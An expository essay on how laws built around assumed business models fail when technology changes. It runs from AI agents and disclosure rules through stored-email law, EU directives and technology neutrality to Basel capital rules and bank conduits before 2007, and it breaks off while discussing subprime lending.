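# How regulating around current business models fails when AI capabilities shift suddenly

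## What it means for a rule to depend on a business model

Lawmakers usually write a rule with a particular way of carrying on the regulated activity in mind. For a banking rule, they picture a bank that lends money and waits for repayment. For an AI rule, they may picture a company that trains a model and sells access to it. Each picture includes a business model, meaning who makes the product, who supplies it to whom and in what form, who pays, and who controls its use. Chris Reed, a scholar of technology law, coined the term "embedded business model" for a way of doing business that lawmakers assume without saying so in the law. This assumption can cause problems after a capability shift, which is a change in what a technology can do that makes other ways of using or supplying it practical. The rule stays in force unchanged while the activity takes a form that its drafters did not picture.

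A law might require a company to tell users of its chatbot that they are talking to a machine. This works while the product is a chat window, because the person who might be fooled is the one typing, and the company controls the screen where the notice appears. But the company might start selling an AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. A customer could ask the agent to find a cheaper flat, then leave it alone for a week while it writes to landlords, haggles over the rent and books viewings. The company can comply with the law by notifying the customer, who already knows the agent is software. The landlords don't know, but the law doesn't require the company to tell them because they aren't its users.

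### How people get access to an AI model

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. A developer can supply the model in several ways, which differ in who controls it.

The developer of a chat product runs the model and offers it to the public through a web page or an app. A user types a question and reads the answer. The developer can see the whole exchange, add a notice to it, or close the user's account.

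An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which another company's program sends requests to the model and receives answers. The developer still runs the model and can cut off a customer's access, but the customer designs the product and deals with the public. The developer sees the requests but often doesn't know who is using the product.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot watch what people do with the copies and cannot recall them.

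An agent is a way of using a model, and people can build one on any of these forms of supply. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, uses the word for advanced systems that can act autonomously to pursue goals. A program gives the model tools, such as a browser or an email account, and runs it in a loop. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that older legal definitions miss this loop. Several influential ones, including the definition in the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), were drafted when an AI system took an input and produced an output. It then made sense to ask whether a person had reviewed the output before anyone acted on it, but an agent may take many steps on live outside systems before anyone looks.

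### The parts of a rule

A rule of this kind has four parts. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, such as offering a chatbot to the public or passing a computing threshold. The regulated party is whoever must act, and the duty is what that party must do. The point of control is where the party can affect the activity, such as a screen, a customer's account, or the decision to release.

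A rule's trigger, regulated party, duties and point of control can each contain an unstated assumption about the business model. If the trigger is the release of a model, the drafters have assumed that a model matters little until its developer supplies it to someone else. If the regulated party is "the provider", they have assumed that one company knows what the system is for. A duty to test before sale makes sense if the product stays roughly the same after the test. Control through customer accounts is possible for a chat product or an API, but not once the model's weights are public.

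Laws tend to make several assumptions of this sort at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act relies on being able to trace a risk to a single technical artefact, assess it at a fixed time and attribute it to a predefined set of actors. According to the study, the Act covers agents in principle but fits them poorly. Poor fit is harder to see from the text of a law than a gap in scope.

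### Three ways of failing

A rule fails most plainly when people stop doing the thing that triggers it. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress put a royalty on recorders and blank media to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, where people could copy without paying the royalty or breaking the Act. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal it, but Congress would need another law to reach the original goal.

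American wiretapping law, which protected messages while they were being transferred, is a less obvious case. When Secret Service agents seized a computer that ran a bulletin board and read and deleted the emails stored on it, a court held that they had not broken the wiretapping law, because the messages were in storage. A telephone company ordinarily keeps no recording of the conversations it carries, but an email service has to hold a copy of each message until the recipient collects it. As communication moved from telephone to email, the wiretapping law therefore didn't protect messages while they waited to be collected.

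In other cases the rule is triggered but places the duty on someone who lacks the knowledge or control to carry it out. Bennett Moses gives an example from the American railways. In 1842 a court held that railway workers took on the risk of injury at work, partly on the ground that everyone would be safest if workers had reason to take care. That may have been sound at the time, but inventors later produced power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the companies could fit. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes and about a third had automatic couplers. The companies had little incentive to do more, since the law left the cost of accidents with the injured. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory and barred any company that failed to install it from arguing that its workers had accepted the risk.

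In *The E-Commerce Directive, Consumer Transactions, and the Digital Single Market*, Roger Brownsword (2018) expects a similar displacement in consumer law. Once machines handle routine purchases from start to finish, rules addressed to buyers and sellers will guide few decisions, and the people who could act on a rule will be those who design and supply the purchasing system.

The remaining way a rule can fail is the hardest to detect, because compliance figures look excellent even though the rule no longer protects anyone. A New York rule requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, on the assumption that a car is out of control when the driver lets go. In a car that steers itself reliably, keeping a hand on the wheel makes nobody safer, though it does some good in a car that still needs a person to take over at short notice. The chatbot notice fails in the same way when the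 customer already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

Obeying a rule can even defeat its purpose. Bennett Moses describes American states that wanted to keep the range open for cattle, and so allowed farmers to recover for damage by stray animals only if they had put up a lawful fence. Fencing was expensive when the legislatures made this rule, but barbed wire later made it cheap. Farmers then built the fences the statutes required, and the open range shrank.

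### What legal scholars call the problem

Rules depended on how businesses operated long before computers. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes the older rules of crime, tort and contract as products of small communities "where horses, not machines, did the heavy work". A court there could look for the person who had caused the harm intentionally or carelessly. Industry made that search difficult and often fruitless, and from the mid-nineteenth century English and American courts stopped requiring proof of intent or negligence for offences such as selling adulterated food.

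Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds. New conduct may need its own law. It may be unclear how existing law applies. A rule may cover too much or too little. A rule may also be obsolete because the conduct it governs has disappeared, the facts that justified it have changed, or enforcing it now costs too much. Most of the failures described above involve rules that cover too little or have become obsolete.

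Brownsword uses the term regulatory connection for the task of keeping law matched to a technology and to the purposes people use it for. *Kickstarting Reconnection* (Manwaring, 2017) explains the opposite, disconnection, as a gap between law made for an earlier setting and the new things, activities and relationships that a technology makes possible. A business model consists largely of relationships, and these can change a good deal even when the device people use looks the same.

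The most systematic account is recent. João Pedro Favaretto Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works from 1930 to 2024 and drew a single definition out of the cases in them. A rule is obsolete when changed circumstances undermine its assumptions and so make it less likely to produce predominantly desirable social effects. This can happen by four routes, and a rule may travel more than one:

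- People become less likely to obey the rule, as with copyright once copying online was cheap.
- People obey it, but obedience no longer brings about the aim, as with the wiretapping law and stored email.
- The aim itself has lapsed. An 1872 Californian presumption that a husband was the father of his wife's child spared families a dispute that nobody could settle, and then paternity tests settled it.
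- The rule begins to do harm that its makers did not foresee. Landowners once owned the air above their land "up to the heavens", which would have grounded the aeroplane.

Salvador concedes that the diagnosis is only partly a matter of fact, since people disagree about what a rule is for. Those who think the chatbot notice is meant to keep lonely users from mistaking a program for a friend will say that agents leave it intact, while those who think it is meant to stop machines from passing as people will say that it has failed. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) distinguish doubt about whether a law applies from doubt about whether it still achieves its aims, and they treat which institution should decide as a further uncertainty. A court ruling on whether a landlord counts as a "user", for example, will not establish whether the notice does any good.

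### Other causes that look the same

Salvador uses "obsolescence" only for failure caused by unforeseen change, not for failure caused by defects of design, communication or implementation. These are easy to confuse in practice, because an observer sees a harmful activity that a rule does not cover, and that gap can have several quite different causes.

Legislators may have set a threshold high on purpose. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a smaller model causes harm. If the legislature chose the figure to spare small firms, knowing that some risky models would escape, the law is working as intended, whether or not the choice was wise. Bennett Moses notes that a loose match between a rule and its goal at the time of drafting is usually deliberate, for the sake of clarity, speed or compromise. But if better methods later allow small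 models to do what only large ones could do before, the capability shift has changed the tradeoff that the legislature accepted.

A rule can also fail because it is weakly enforced. Brownsword (2019), in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, treats this as a challenge separate from connection. Regulators run short of staff or expertise, industries capture them, and people resist rules that cut against their interests. Many drivers, for example, use their phones at the wheel even though the ban covers exactly that conduct. The two problems can be hard to separate, however, because technology can itself make a rule expensive to enforce. Bennett Moses and Salvador both discuss online copying as obsolescence for that reason. To tell the problems apart, it helps to ask whether a well-staffed regulator would have succeeded with the same text.

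The third cause is regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm reorganises its activity so that a lighter rule applies, while the economic substance stays much the same. Bennett Moses compares the inventor with the tax lawyer. A lawyer who finds a loophole changes a client's conduct to escape the rule, whereas nobody invented the railway to get round the law of carriage. The test is therefore whether firms would have adopted the new arrangement if the rule had never existed, and motive and timing are evidence of this. Often the rule will be only part of the reason. A developer might keep a model in-house both because it earns more there and because releasing it would bring duties. To the extent that the rule caused the move, redrawing its boundary may just lead firms to reorganise again.

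### When old rules hold, and what wording can do

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, warns against exaggerating how often laws fail, since most apply to new technology without any confusion. Traffic rules, for example, cover cars with electric windows. A Massachusetts court readily accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram. Manwaring points out that stealing a driverless car is the same crime as stealing any other car, though it is much less clear who pays if the stolen car then crashes. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection I*, observe that general doctrines such as product liability still give some protection where there is no special law.

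*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed, time-tested legal system rarely needs to respond to new technology, and that premature rules may lock in early designs. This is persuasive for general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which apply whatever technology someone uses. It is weaker for a statute written to apply only to one way of doing business, because that statute has already locked in an early design.

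The natural remedy is to define rules more broadly, by aim or effect, without naming a technology. Lawyers call this technology neutrality, and its drawback is a loss of precision. People who face penalties can fairly expect a precise rule, but Brownsword observes that the more accurately legislators describe a technology, the sooner the description becomes outdated. Bennett Moses uses car brakes as an example. A law could require anti-lock brakes. Requiring every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road would be fairer to other designs, but it would still penalise an imaginary car that bounced harmlessly off obstacles. A law against harmful collisions would accommodate the bouncing car but not some stranger invention. A command to act so as to preserve human life would cover every future machine but give a car maker almost no guidance. An alternative wording is therefore better only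 if legislators could have written it with what they knew at the time and the people bound by it could have worked out what to do.

Four questions help to tell one case from another:

1. What did the rule assume about who makes, supplies, pays for and controls the thing?
2. What changed: the technology, or only the way firms arranged themselves around the rule?
3. How did the rule fail, if it did? Did the trigger stop firing, did the duty fall on a party without knowledge or control, or did people obey to no purpose?
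4. Would another wording, available at the time, have held?

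## Early computer and internet laws, 1986 to 2007

### Email and the 180-day line

American wiretapping law did not protect stored email, which Congress had covered separately in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act set the conditions on which the government could make a service provider hand over its customers' messages. If an email had been in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less, investigators needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. For older messages, they could use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or a court order, which required only reasonable grounds to think the message relevant to a criminal investigation. These weaker rules also covered whatever a customer kept with a "remote computing service", a company that rented out storage and processing.

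This line made sense given how email worked in 1986. Disk space was expensive, and a service typically held a message only until the customer dialled in and downloaded it. The usual explanation is that a message still on the server after six months looked like abandoned property, or like a business record the customer had left with someone else. The Supreme Court had held in 1976 that customers had no constitutional claim to privacy in business records held by their banks.

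Cheap storage removed the reason for the age limit. When Google opened Gmail in 2004, it gave each user a gigabyte of free space, so people no longer had to delete their mail. They might care about a two-year-old message as much as one from that morning, but investigators could read the older one without a warrant. Calabrese (2015) told Congress, on behalf of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, that the age limit was only part of the problem, because people could not easily tell which stored records the Act covered.

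Both problems arose in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeal by Steven Warshak, a seller of herbal supplements whom a jury had convicted of fraud. In October 2004 the government asked his email provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future messages. It obtained about 27,000 emails, by subpoena in January 2005 and by court order in May, and told him a year later. Warshak's account worked the way email did in 1986. NuVox deleted messages once he had downloaded them, and the copies existed only because the government had asked for them. The first batch was also well under 180 days old. The government argued that an email the customer had already opened was no longer in "electronic storage", so its age didn't matter. Another appeals court had rejected that reading.

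The Sixth Circuit applied the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It compared an email provider to a post office, where police need a warrant to open a letter even though any mail handler could tear open the envelope. It held that the government needed a warrant to obtain the contents of email, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to obtain them without one. The ruling did not help Warshak, because the agents had relied in good faith on a statute that nobody had successfully challenged in 24 years.

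The ruling fixed only part of the problem. It bound courts in only four states, and the judges accepted that a provider's terms of service might defeat a customer's expectation of privacy, for instance if the provider announced that it would inspect and monitor email. The protection therefore still depended partly on how providers did business. Bills pending in Congress in 2015, which the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* describes, would have abolished the 180-day rule and required a warrant for all stored email. The House passed one of them unanimously in 2016, but the Senate did not pass it.

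### Reed on embedded business models

Few people used email in 1986, which partly excuses that year's drafters. In *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, Reed (2007) found a similar fault in laws whose drafters had tried hard to allow for change. European legislators had aimed for technology neutrality since the late 1990s, and Reed thinks they mostly achieved it. The definitions in the Data Protection Directive, for example, fit a punched-card machine as well as a modern computer. Yet these laws still adapted poorly to change and had effects that nobody wanted.

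Reed blames embedded business models. A law can be neutral about machines and still require people to organise themselves in a particular way, usually without its drafters noticing. (Reed and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents in 2026.)

Writing a business model into law does little harm if business practice has already settled. Britain's Partnership Act of 1890 and its company law each contain a definite business model, and both have lasted. Before 1862, while people were still trying out new corporate structures, Parliament had to amend company legislation constantly. Legislators tend to regulate information technology at a similarly early stage, while practice is still changing.

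The oldest business model Reed found was in the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which was based on laws passed by the German state of Hesse in 1970 and Sweden in 1973. An organisation then usually had one computer, kept each set of data in one place on cards or tape, and let only a few technicians near it. By 1995 offices used networks of personal computers, and the drafters dropped the concept of the "data file" for everything except paper records. But they still assumed that an organisation decides centrally what data to collect, that its staff merely carry out the decision, and that using data abroad means sending a copy abroad.

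In a university, however, any lecturer could start a private database of students' progress without telling anyone. The Directive required the university to notify a national authority beforehand of what data it would use and why, so universities and companies listed categories so broad that the public learned almost nothing from them. Read strictly, the Directive made nearly every academic a "controller" who personally had to notify the authority and answer students who asked to see their data. Reed thought only the smallest organisations could comply fully.

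Reed was less reliable on transfers abroad. The Directive restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the European Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page did not transfer it to the people abroad who could read it. Reed inferred that a firm could avoid the restriction by keeping its data in Europe and letting an overseas contractor work on it remotely. But the case concerned a parish worker's home page, and European data protection authorities have since treated remote access from abroad as a transfer.

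The problem with the Databases Directive of 1996 had little to do with technology. Legislators created a new right for anyone who invested substantially in "obtaining, verification or presentation" of a database's contents, and they meant it to cover valuable databases generally. That wording suits a company that gathers other people's data better than one that generates its own. When the bookmaker William Hill used data from the British Horseracing Board's database, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that money spent on creating data did not count, and the Board lost. Reed saw only one way round this, which was to set up a separate company and license the data to it so that it could compile the database. In Salvador's terms this is a design defect rather than obsolescence, because organisations like the Board were already generating their own data when legislators chose the wording.

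The e-Signatures Directive of 1999 made certifiers liable for identity checks that other parties often carried out. Its drafters expected people to buy a single all-purpose signature certificate from an independent certifier, which would check their identity and be liable for carelessness. That business proved unviable. Instead, employers and trade associations arranged certificates for their own staff and members and checked identities themselves. Under the Directive, someone who relied on a false signature had no direct claim against the employer who had failed to check. The certifier might escape liability too, because it had reasonably delegated the job. If it did not, it would pass the risk to the employer by contract, and the employer would then insist that nobody use the certificates outside its own group. That restriction worked against the legislators' goal of a signature usable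 across Europe.

The e-Money Directive of 2000 was built around two business models, one by accident and one deliberately. Legislators pictured a digital banknote, with the value stored on a chip card. PayPal instead kept balances in its own accounts and moved money by book entry, so it was doubtful whether it issued electronic money as the directive defined it, and it obtained British authorisation to be safe. The deliberate choice was to require issuers to be regulated financial institutions that did almost nothing else, largely so that they would not have an advantage over banks. Mobile phone companies already held their customers' prepaid credit and could easily have let them spend it with other merchants, but a phone company that became an authorised issuer would have had to stop providing telephone services. This restriction owed at least as much to protecting existing firms as to a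 lack of foresight.

Outside Europe, Reed looks at two laws that treated internet service providers like publishers or film distributors, who choose what they put out. Australia applied its film classifications to online content in 1999 and required providers to obey a removal notice by the end of the next business day. Providers were exempt if they operated a "restricted access system", so they gave customers filtering software, which a knowledgeable child could adjust. The providers complied with the law, but as far as Reed could tell, little or no censorship took place.

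The American case is weaker evidence. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send indecent material to minors. It also protected providers from liability as publishers of other people's words, so that they could filter content without fear of lawsuits. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency offences on free-speech grounds in 1997, and later courts read the liability protection very broadly. Reed concludes that Congress wanted providers to police the internet and got the opposite. But because half of the scheme had been struck down, nobody can say how well the whole would have worked.

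### Reed's advice to drafters

Reed recommends that drafters first write down the business model they have in mind, then compare it with what people already do and what researchers expect. For e-money the comparison would have been easy, since account-based payment systems were already operating. Drafters should also be wary of borrowing rules from an industry that looks similar, and should check that their draft neither requires the business model they assumed nor favours it over others.

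To help with this, legislators should state the aim of a rule, regulate conduct rather than the status of an institution, and avoid describing how people carry out the conduct. If the e-Signatures Directive had made whoever checks a signer's identity liable for the check, the employer would have become liable when it took over the checks. If the Databases Directive had protected substantial investment in "making" a database, without defining making, the Horseracing Board would probably have won. Detail belongs in guidance and industry codes, which regulators and firms can change quickly.

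Ideally, legislators would wait for practice to settle before legislating, as the United States decided to do with e-money in 1996. Reed doubts that they can often resist the pressure to act. Some later writers would go further than waiting and leave new technology to the common law.

Some analogies with older industries hold, including the one the court relied on in *Warshak*. An email provider carries messages without choosing their contents, much as a post office does. The comparison between a 1990s service provider and a publisher failed because the rules for publishers relied on their control over content, and the provider did not select and edit the pages its customers could reach.

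### The case for technology neutrality

Business-model neutrality was meant to complete technology neutrality, and it inherits the same difficulties. The American government used the term technology neutrality in a 1997 policy on electronic commerce, and European officials adopted it the following year. Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that its proponents meant different things by it.

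*The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Texas Law Review, 2010), by the American law professor Paul Ohm, sets out the case for technology-neutral laws in order to argue against it. Supporters of such laws say that similar cases should be treated alike, that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, and that legislators understand it poorly. Their main example was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which made it much harder to intercept a foreigner's call on a cable inside the United States than one sent by satellite. As traffic moved to fibre-optic cable, officials complained that they needed court orders for calls that Congress had never meant to protect. Congress largely removed the distinction in 2007 and 2008.

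The general definition of a computer in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking, has lasted well. In the 1980s Congress defined a computer as, in essence, any high-speed device that processes data by performing "logical, arithmetic, or storage functions". In 2005 a federal court applied this definition to a city's emergency radio system, and noted that it would also cover every mobile phone and iPod. The definition lasted because it describes what a computer does. The offence also depends very little on a business model, because breaking into a computer does harm however its maker sold it, and the duty falls on the intruder, who always controls the intrusion. The exceptions that Congress wrote for automated typewriters and hand-held calculators became outdated much faster. The Act's general wording also caused uncertainty, because the offence depends on access "without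 authorization", and courts argued for years about whether someone who broke an employer's computer policy had committed a crime.

### The case against

When a law uses a general term, someone has to settle its meaning later. The Data Protection Directive used the word "transfer" 29 times without defining it, and eight years passed before the European Court of Justice ruled on how the term applied to web pages. Meanwhile, firms that wanted to send work overseas had to build complicated legal structures. American courts disagreed for years about whether an opened email was in "electronic storage", so police, providers and customers had to guess how the law applied.

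Neutrality can also carry old mistakes into new settings. Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, argued on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that the Fourth Amendment should serve the same function online as offline. Rick Horowitz, a defence lawyer, objected that the Supreme Court had got the offline rules badly wrong, so copying them would achieve little.

Ohm's own objection is that a general law can expand without any legislator deciding that it should. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to make their systems easy to wiretap. The hearings were almost entirely about digital telephone switches, but the law's wording was general, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and internet telephony. Congress had heard hardly any evidence on either. Neutrality may also discourage legislators from checking the facts. A central claim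 in the case for amending the surveillance act was that satellites carried nearly all transoceanic calls in 1978. David Kris, later a senior Justice Department official, called this exaggerated because cables had also carried many calls.

Ohm therefore wants surveillance laws to name technologies, so that the laws lapse when the technology changes and the government has to return to the legislature. He calls this a technology sunset. His model is the old American law on recording "numbers dialed", which covered landlines and mobile phones, where the privacy questions were similar, but did not cover the internet, where they were different. Congress then had to decide what to do about the internet, although Ohm dislikes the open-ended wording it chose in 2001. Drafters can also be too specific. In 2002 Congress ordered reports on an FBI monitoring tool and identified it by its model name, DCS-1000,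 when "packet-capture device" would have covered its successors and competitors.

The proposal works best for laws that give the government a power, because officials who want that power back have a strong reason to return to Congress when the law lapses. When a law that restrains someone lapses, the people it protected have to do the lobbying, and they may be scattered or unaware of the change. The Stored Communications Act is a difficult example for Ohm because its protection for email weakened as storage became cheap, and the government had no reason to complain. Ohm answers that background rules, chiefly the Fourth Amendment, fill the gap. They did so in *Warshak*, but only after 24 years. Ohm limits the argument to surveillance and does not claim that laws in general should name technologies.

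### The state of knowledge in 2007

By 2007, a careful drafter could have known that technology-neutral language was not enough and that assumptions about who does what also needed checking. Reed's cases also show that better information was often available. For example, by 1999, the year of the Directive, specialists had described the employer's role in checking signatures. Reed could not point to any successes, because no legislature had yet followed the method from start to finish.

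Another limit of these cases is that very little went suddenly wrong in them. The harms were uninformative notices, lost licence fees and payment services that arrived late. Legislators could watch PayPal grow for years before deciding how to respond, and the European Union replaced the e-Money Directive in 2009, dropping the rule that barred issuers from almost any other business. Advice to wait until practice settles is easy to accept when waiting does so little harm, but it is much harder to follow if a new way of doing business can cause serious losses before anyone outside the industry understands it.

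Reed cited banking and finance as an example of regulation that had coped well with new business models, with statutes setting general principles and supervisors able to revise the detail quickly. The paper appeared in 2007, as losses on American mortgages were beginning to reach the banks.

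## Bank capital rules and securitization, 1988 to 2010

Reed was confident in financial regulation because supervisors could revise detailed rules quickly. Bank supervisors did so in 2004, after studying a new way of financing loans and acknowledging that existing capital rules understated its risks. Three years later, that business was at the centre of the first stage of the financial crisis.

### The 1988 Basel accord

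A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, plus a few similar funds, and losses fall on it first. A bank with $100 of loans and $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors and other creditors are at risk. Governments set a minimum because shareholders earn more on each dollar when a bank has less capital, while other banks and taxpayers bear part of the cost if it fails.

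In July 1988 bank supervisors from twelve countries agreed on a common minimum capital requirement. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set it at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which international banks had to reach by the end of 1992. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by a percentage that reflected its risk, then added up the results. Cash and loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of zero, home mortgages 50%, and loans to ordinary companies 100%. A bank with $100 million of company loans needed $8 million of capital, and one with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million.

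This works well for a bank that makes a loan and keeps it until it is repaid. The Basel Committee knew that banks also took risks that did not appear on their balance sheets, and thought it "of great importance that all off-balance-sheet activity should be caught". It assigned promises to pay a conversion factor, which is the share of a promise that counts as if the bank had already lent the money. A guarantee of someone else's debt counted in full, as did a sale of assets in which the bank kept the credit risk. A promise to lend counted at 50% if it ran for more than a year. If it ran for a year or less, it counted at zero because the Committee considered the risk too small to matter.

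A capital requirement of zero was defensible for an ordinary credit line, which a company arranges for emergencies and may never use. The rule assumed a business model in which banks made short-term commitments for that purpose.

### From keeping loans to selling them

Securitization turns loans into investments that other people can buy. Suppose a lender has made several thousand home loans. It sells them to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the loans and is legally separate from the lender, so the lender's bankruptcy would not affect it. The vehicle raises the purchase price by selling securities to investors, which gives the lender its money back to lend again. As homeowners make their monthly payments, the vehicle passes the money on to the investors, usually in a fixed order. Holders of the safest securities are paid first, and holders of the riskiest absorb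 the first losses.

If investors really bear the losses on securitized loans, the lender no longer needs capital against those loans, and a rule that releases the capital is working properly. But the lender may have kept the risk through a side promise, or passed it on and lost its reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Critics blamed securitization for both problems after 2007, though the two complaints concern different parts of the market.

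### Conduits and their guarantees

Banks kept the risk of the assets held in asset-backed commercial paper conduits. A conduit is a special purpose vehicle that a bank sets up and manages. It buys loans, unpaid customer invoices or securities, typically with three to five years to run, and pays for them by selling commercial paper, a form of debt that usually falls due within 30 days. It then sells new paper to repay the old. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) notes that a conduit resembles an ordinary bank because it borrows for short periods and lends for long ones.

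The main buyers were money market funds, which may hold only very safe investments, so almost every conduit needed a guarantee from a stronger institution. A bank could give a credit guarantee, promising to repay the paper whatever happened to the conduit's assets, which regulators treated like holding the loans. Or it could give a liquidity guarantee, promising to repay maturing paper as long as the assets were not in default. A liquidity guarantee appears to cover timing problems, such as paper falling due a week before customers pay their invoices.

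The contracts, however, defined default by signals that were slow to change, such as a credit rating falling below investment grade or the share of late payers crossing a set level. New paper typically matured overnight, so an investor who heard bad news could decline to renew and collect the money from the bank long before the assets counted as in default. A liquidity guarantee therefore protected investors against bad loans about as well as a credit guarantee did.

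A bank with $1,000 million of corporate loans on its balance sheet must hold $80 million of capital against them, because the loans have a risk weight of 100% and the capital requirement is 8%. If the bank moves the loans to a conduit and backs the conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, the guarantee has a conversion factor of zero, so the bank needs no capital against it. The bank must still pay if the loans go bad and investors leave.

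| How the bank finances $1,000 million of company loans | Share that counts | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | 100% | $80 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | 50% | $40 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before the 2004 US rule | 0% | nothing |
| The same conduit, after the 2004 US rule | 10% | $8 million |

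The example leaves out a small credit guarantee, covering 5% to 10% of assets, that conduits with liquidity guarantees typically also had. The usual saving before 2004 was therefore 90% to 95% of the $80 million. In 2003 the rating agency Moody's openly explained in an introductory guide that a conduit let a bank finance its customers without holding additional regulatory capital.

### The 2004 rule

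The energy company Enron collapsed at the end of 2001 after hiding its debts in vehicles built much like conduits. In 2003 the American accounting standards board responded by requiring companies to bring onto their balance sheets any vehicle that left them with most of its risks or rewards. The rule covered many of the banks' conduits, including the full $80 million in the example.

The four federal banking regulators prevented that by letting banks permanently leave conduit assets out of the risk-weighted total. They thought that sponsoring banks generally faced limited risk, as they explained in their joint rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, 2004). In exchange, they ended the zero factor for short-term liquidity guarantees. They accepted that even a short-term guarantee exposes a bank to credit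 risk, because a conduit may call on it at the first sign of trouble.

The regulators had proposed a factor of 20%, which would have meant $16 million in the example. Seven commenters objected that this was too high given how little banks had lost on such guarantees, and six of them suggested 5% to 10%. The regulators broadly agreed and chose 10%, adding that it was closer to the amount of capital banks set aside based on their own internal calculations. But the loss record came from years in which investors had kept renewing their paper, so it contained little information about what would happen if they all stopped.

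The OCC and the other agencies did refuse a commenter's request to exclude conduits from the leverage ratio as well. American banks also had to meet this ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Banks then avoided holding capital against conduits under the ratio by using the accounting rule, which let a bank take a conduit off its balance sheet if it sold the conduit's expected loss to someone else. Because defaults had been rare, the expected loss was tiny. An industry group later put the notes that transferred this loss at about 0.1% of conduit assets, so a bank could remove $1 billion of loans from its balance sheet by selling a note of roughly $1 million. The bank kept the risk of losses larger than expected. Most large American banks did this, according to Acharya and colleagues.

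The amount of conduit paper had been flat since late 2001, when the accounting review began. It started growing again in late 2004. Paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

### August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Investors in conduits then wondered what their own paper was worth. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the rate at which American banks lend to each other rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Lenders declined to renew their loans, which amounted to a bank run, and the total conduit paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

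Acharya and colleagues used Moody's reports and announcements to trace what happened to investors who held conduit paper when the run began. By the end of 2008, conduits had repaid 97.5% of it by value. No conduit with a credit guarantee or a liquidity guarantee defaulted. The defaults were in conduits with weaker guarantees. Conduits that could postpone repayment defaulted on 7.4% of their paper, and structured investment vehicles, which also raised money through longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed, defaulted on 16.6%. The researchers counted a default wherever they found no statement that investors had been repaid, so the actual default rates may be lower.

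The size of the losses is much less certain, because few banks published them. If conduit assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors lost between about $2 billion and $5 billion. Acharya and colleagues call these amounts only suggestive. The split between sponsors and outside investors is more certain than the totals, because it depends on which conduits defaulted and would change much only if those few had far worse assets than the rest.

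Share prices fit the same account. Among 88 large American and European banks, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more in the three days around 9 August than shares in a bank with no conduits. Conduits had made no detectable difference to bank shares in the previous seven months. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state bank, had $12.5 billion of conduit paper against $1.3 billion of capital, and by 17 August it needed a rescue.

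Full capital would not have covered every loss, since 8% of a portfolio cannot absorb a fall of 15%. The researchers argue that it would instead have deterred banks from setting up conduits, by making them unprofitable. The few banks that reported their conduit income earned about 0.1% of the assets a year. On the paper's assumptions, equity costs a bank about 5 percentage points more than short-term debt, so holding 8% in equity costs an extra 0.4% of the assets a year. On the $1,000 million of loans, the bank would have earned $1 million a year and paid an extra $4 million for the capital. The inputs are rough, but they would have to be off by a factor of four for the conduit to break even.

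### Lenders who sold their loans

Most American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit, went to investors without a guarantee of this kind. Critics complained that lenders had become careless with these loans. Lenders that will hold a loan for decades have reason to ask whether the borrower's job is secure, but if they will sell it next month, they have reason to collect only the information the buyer will look at.

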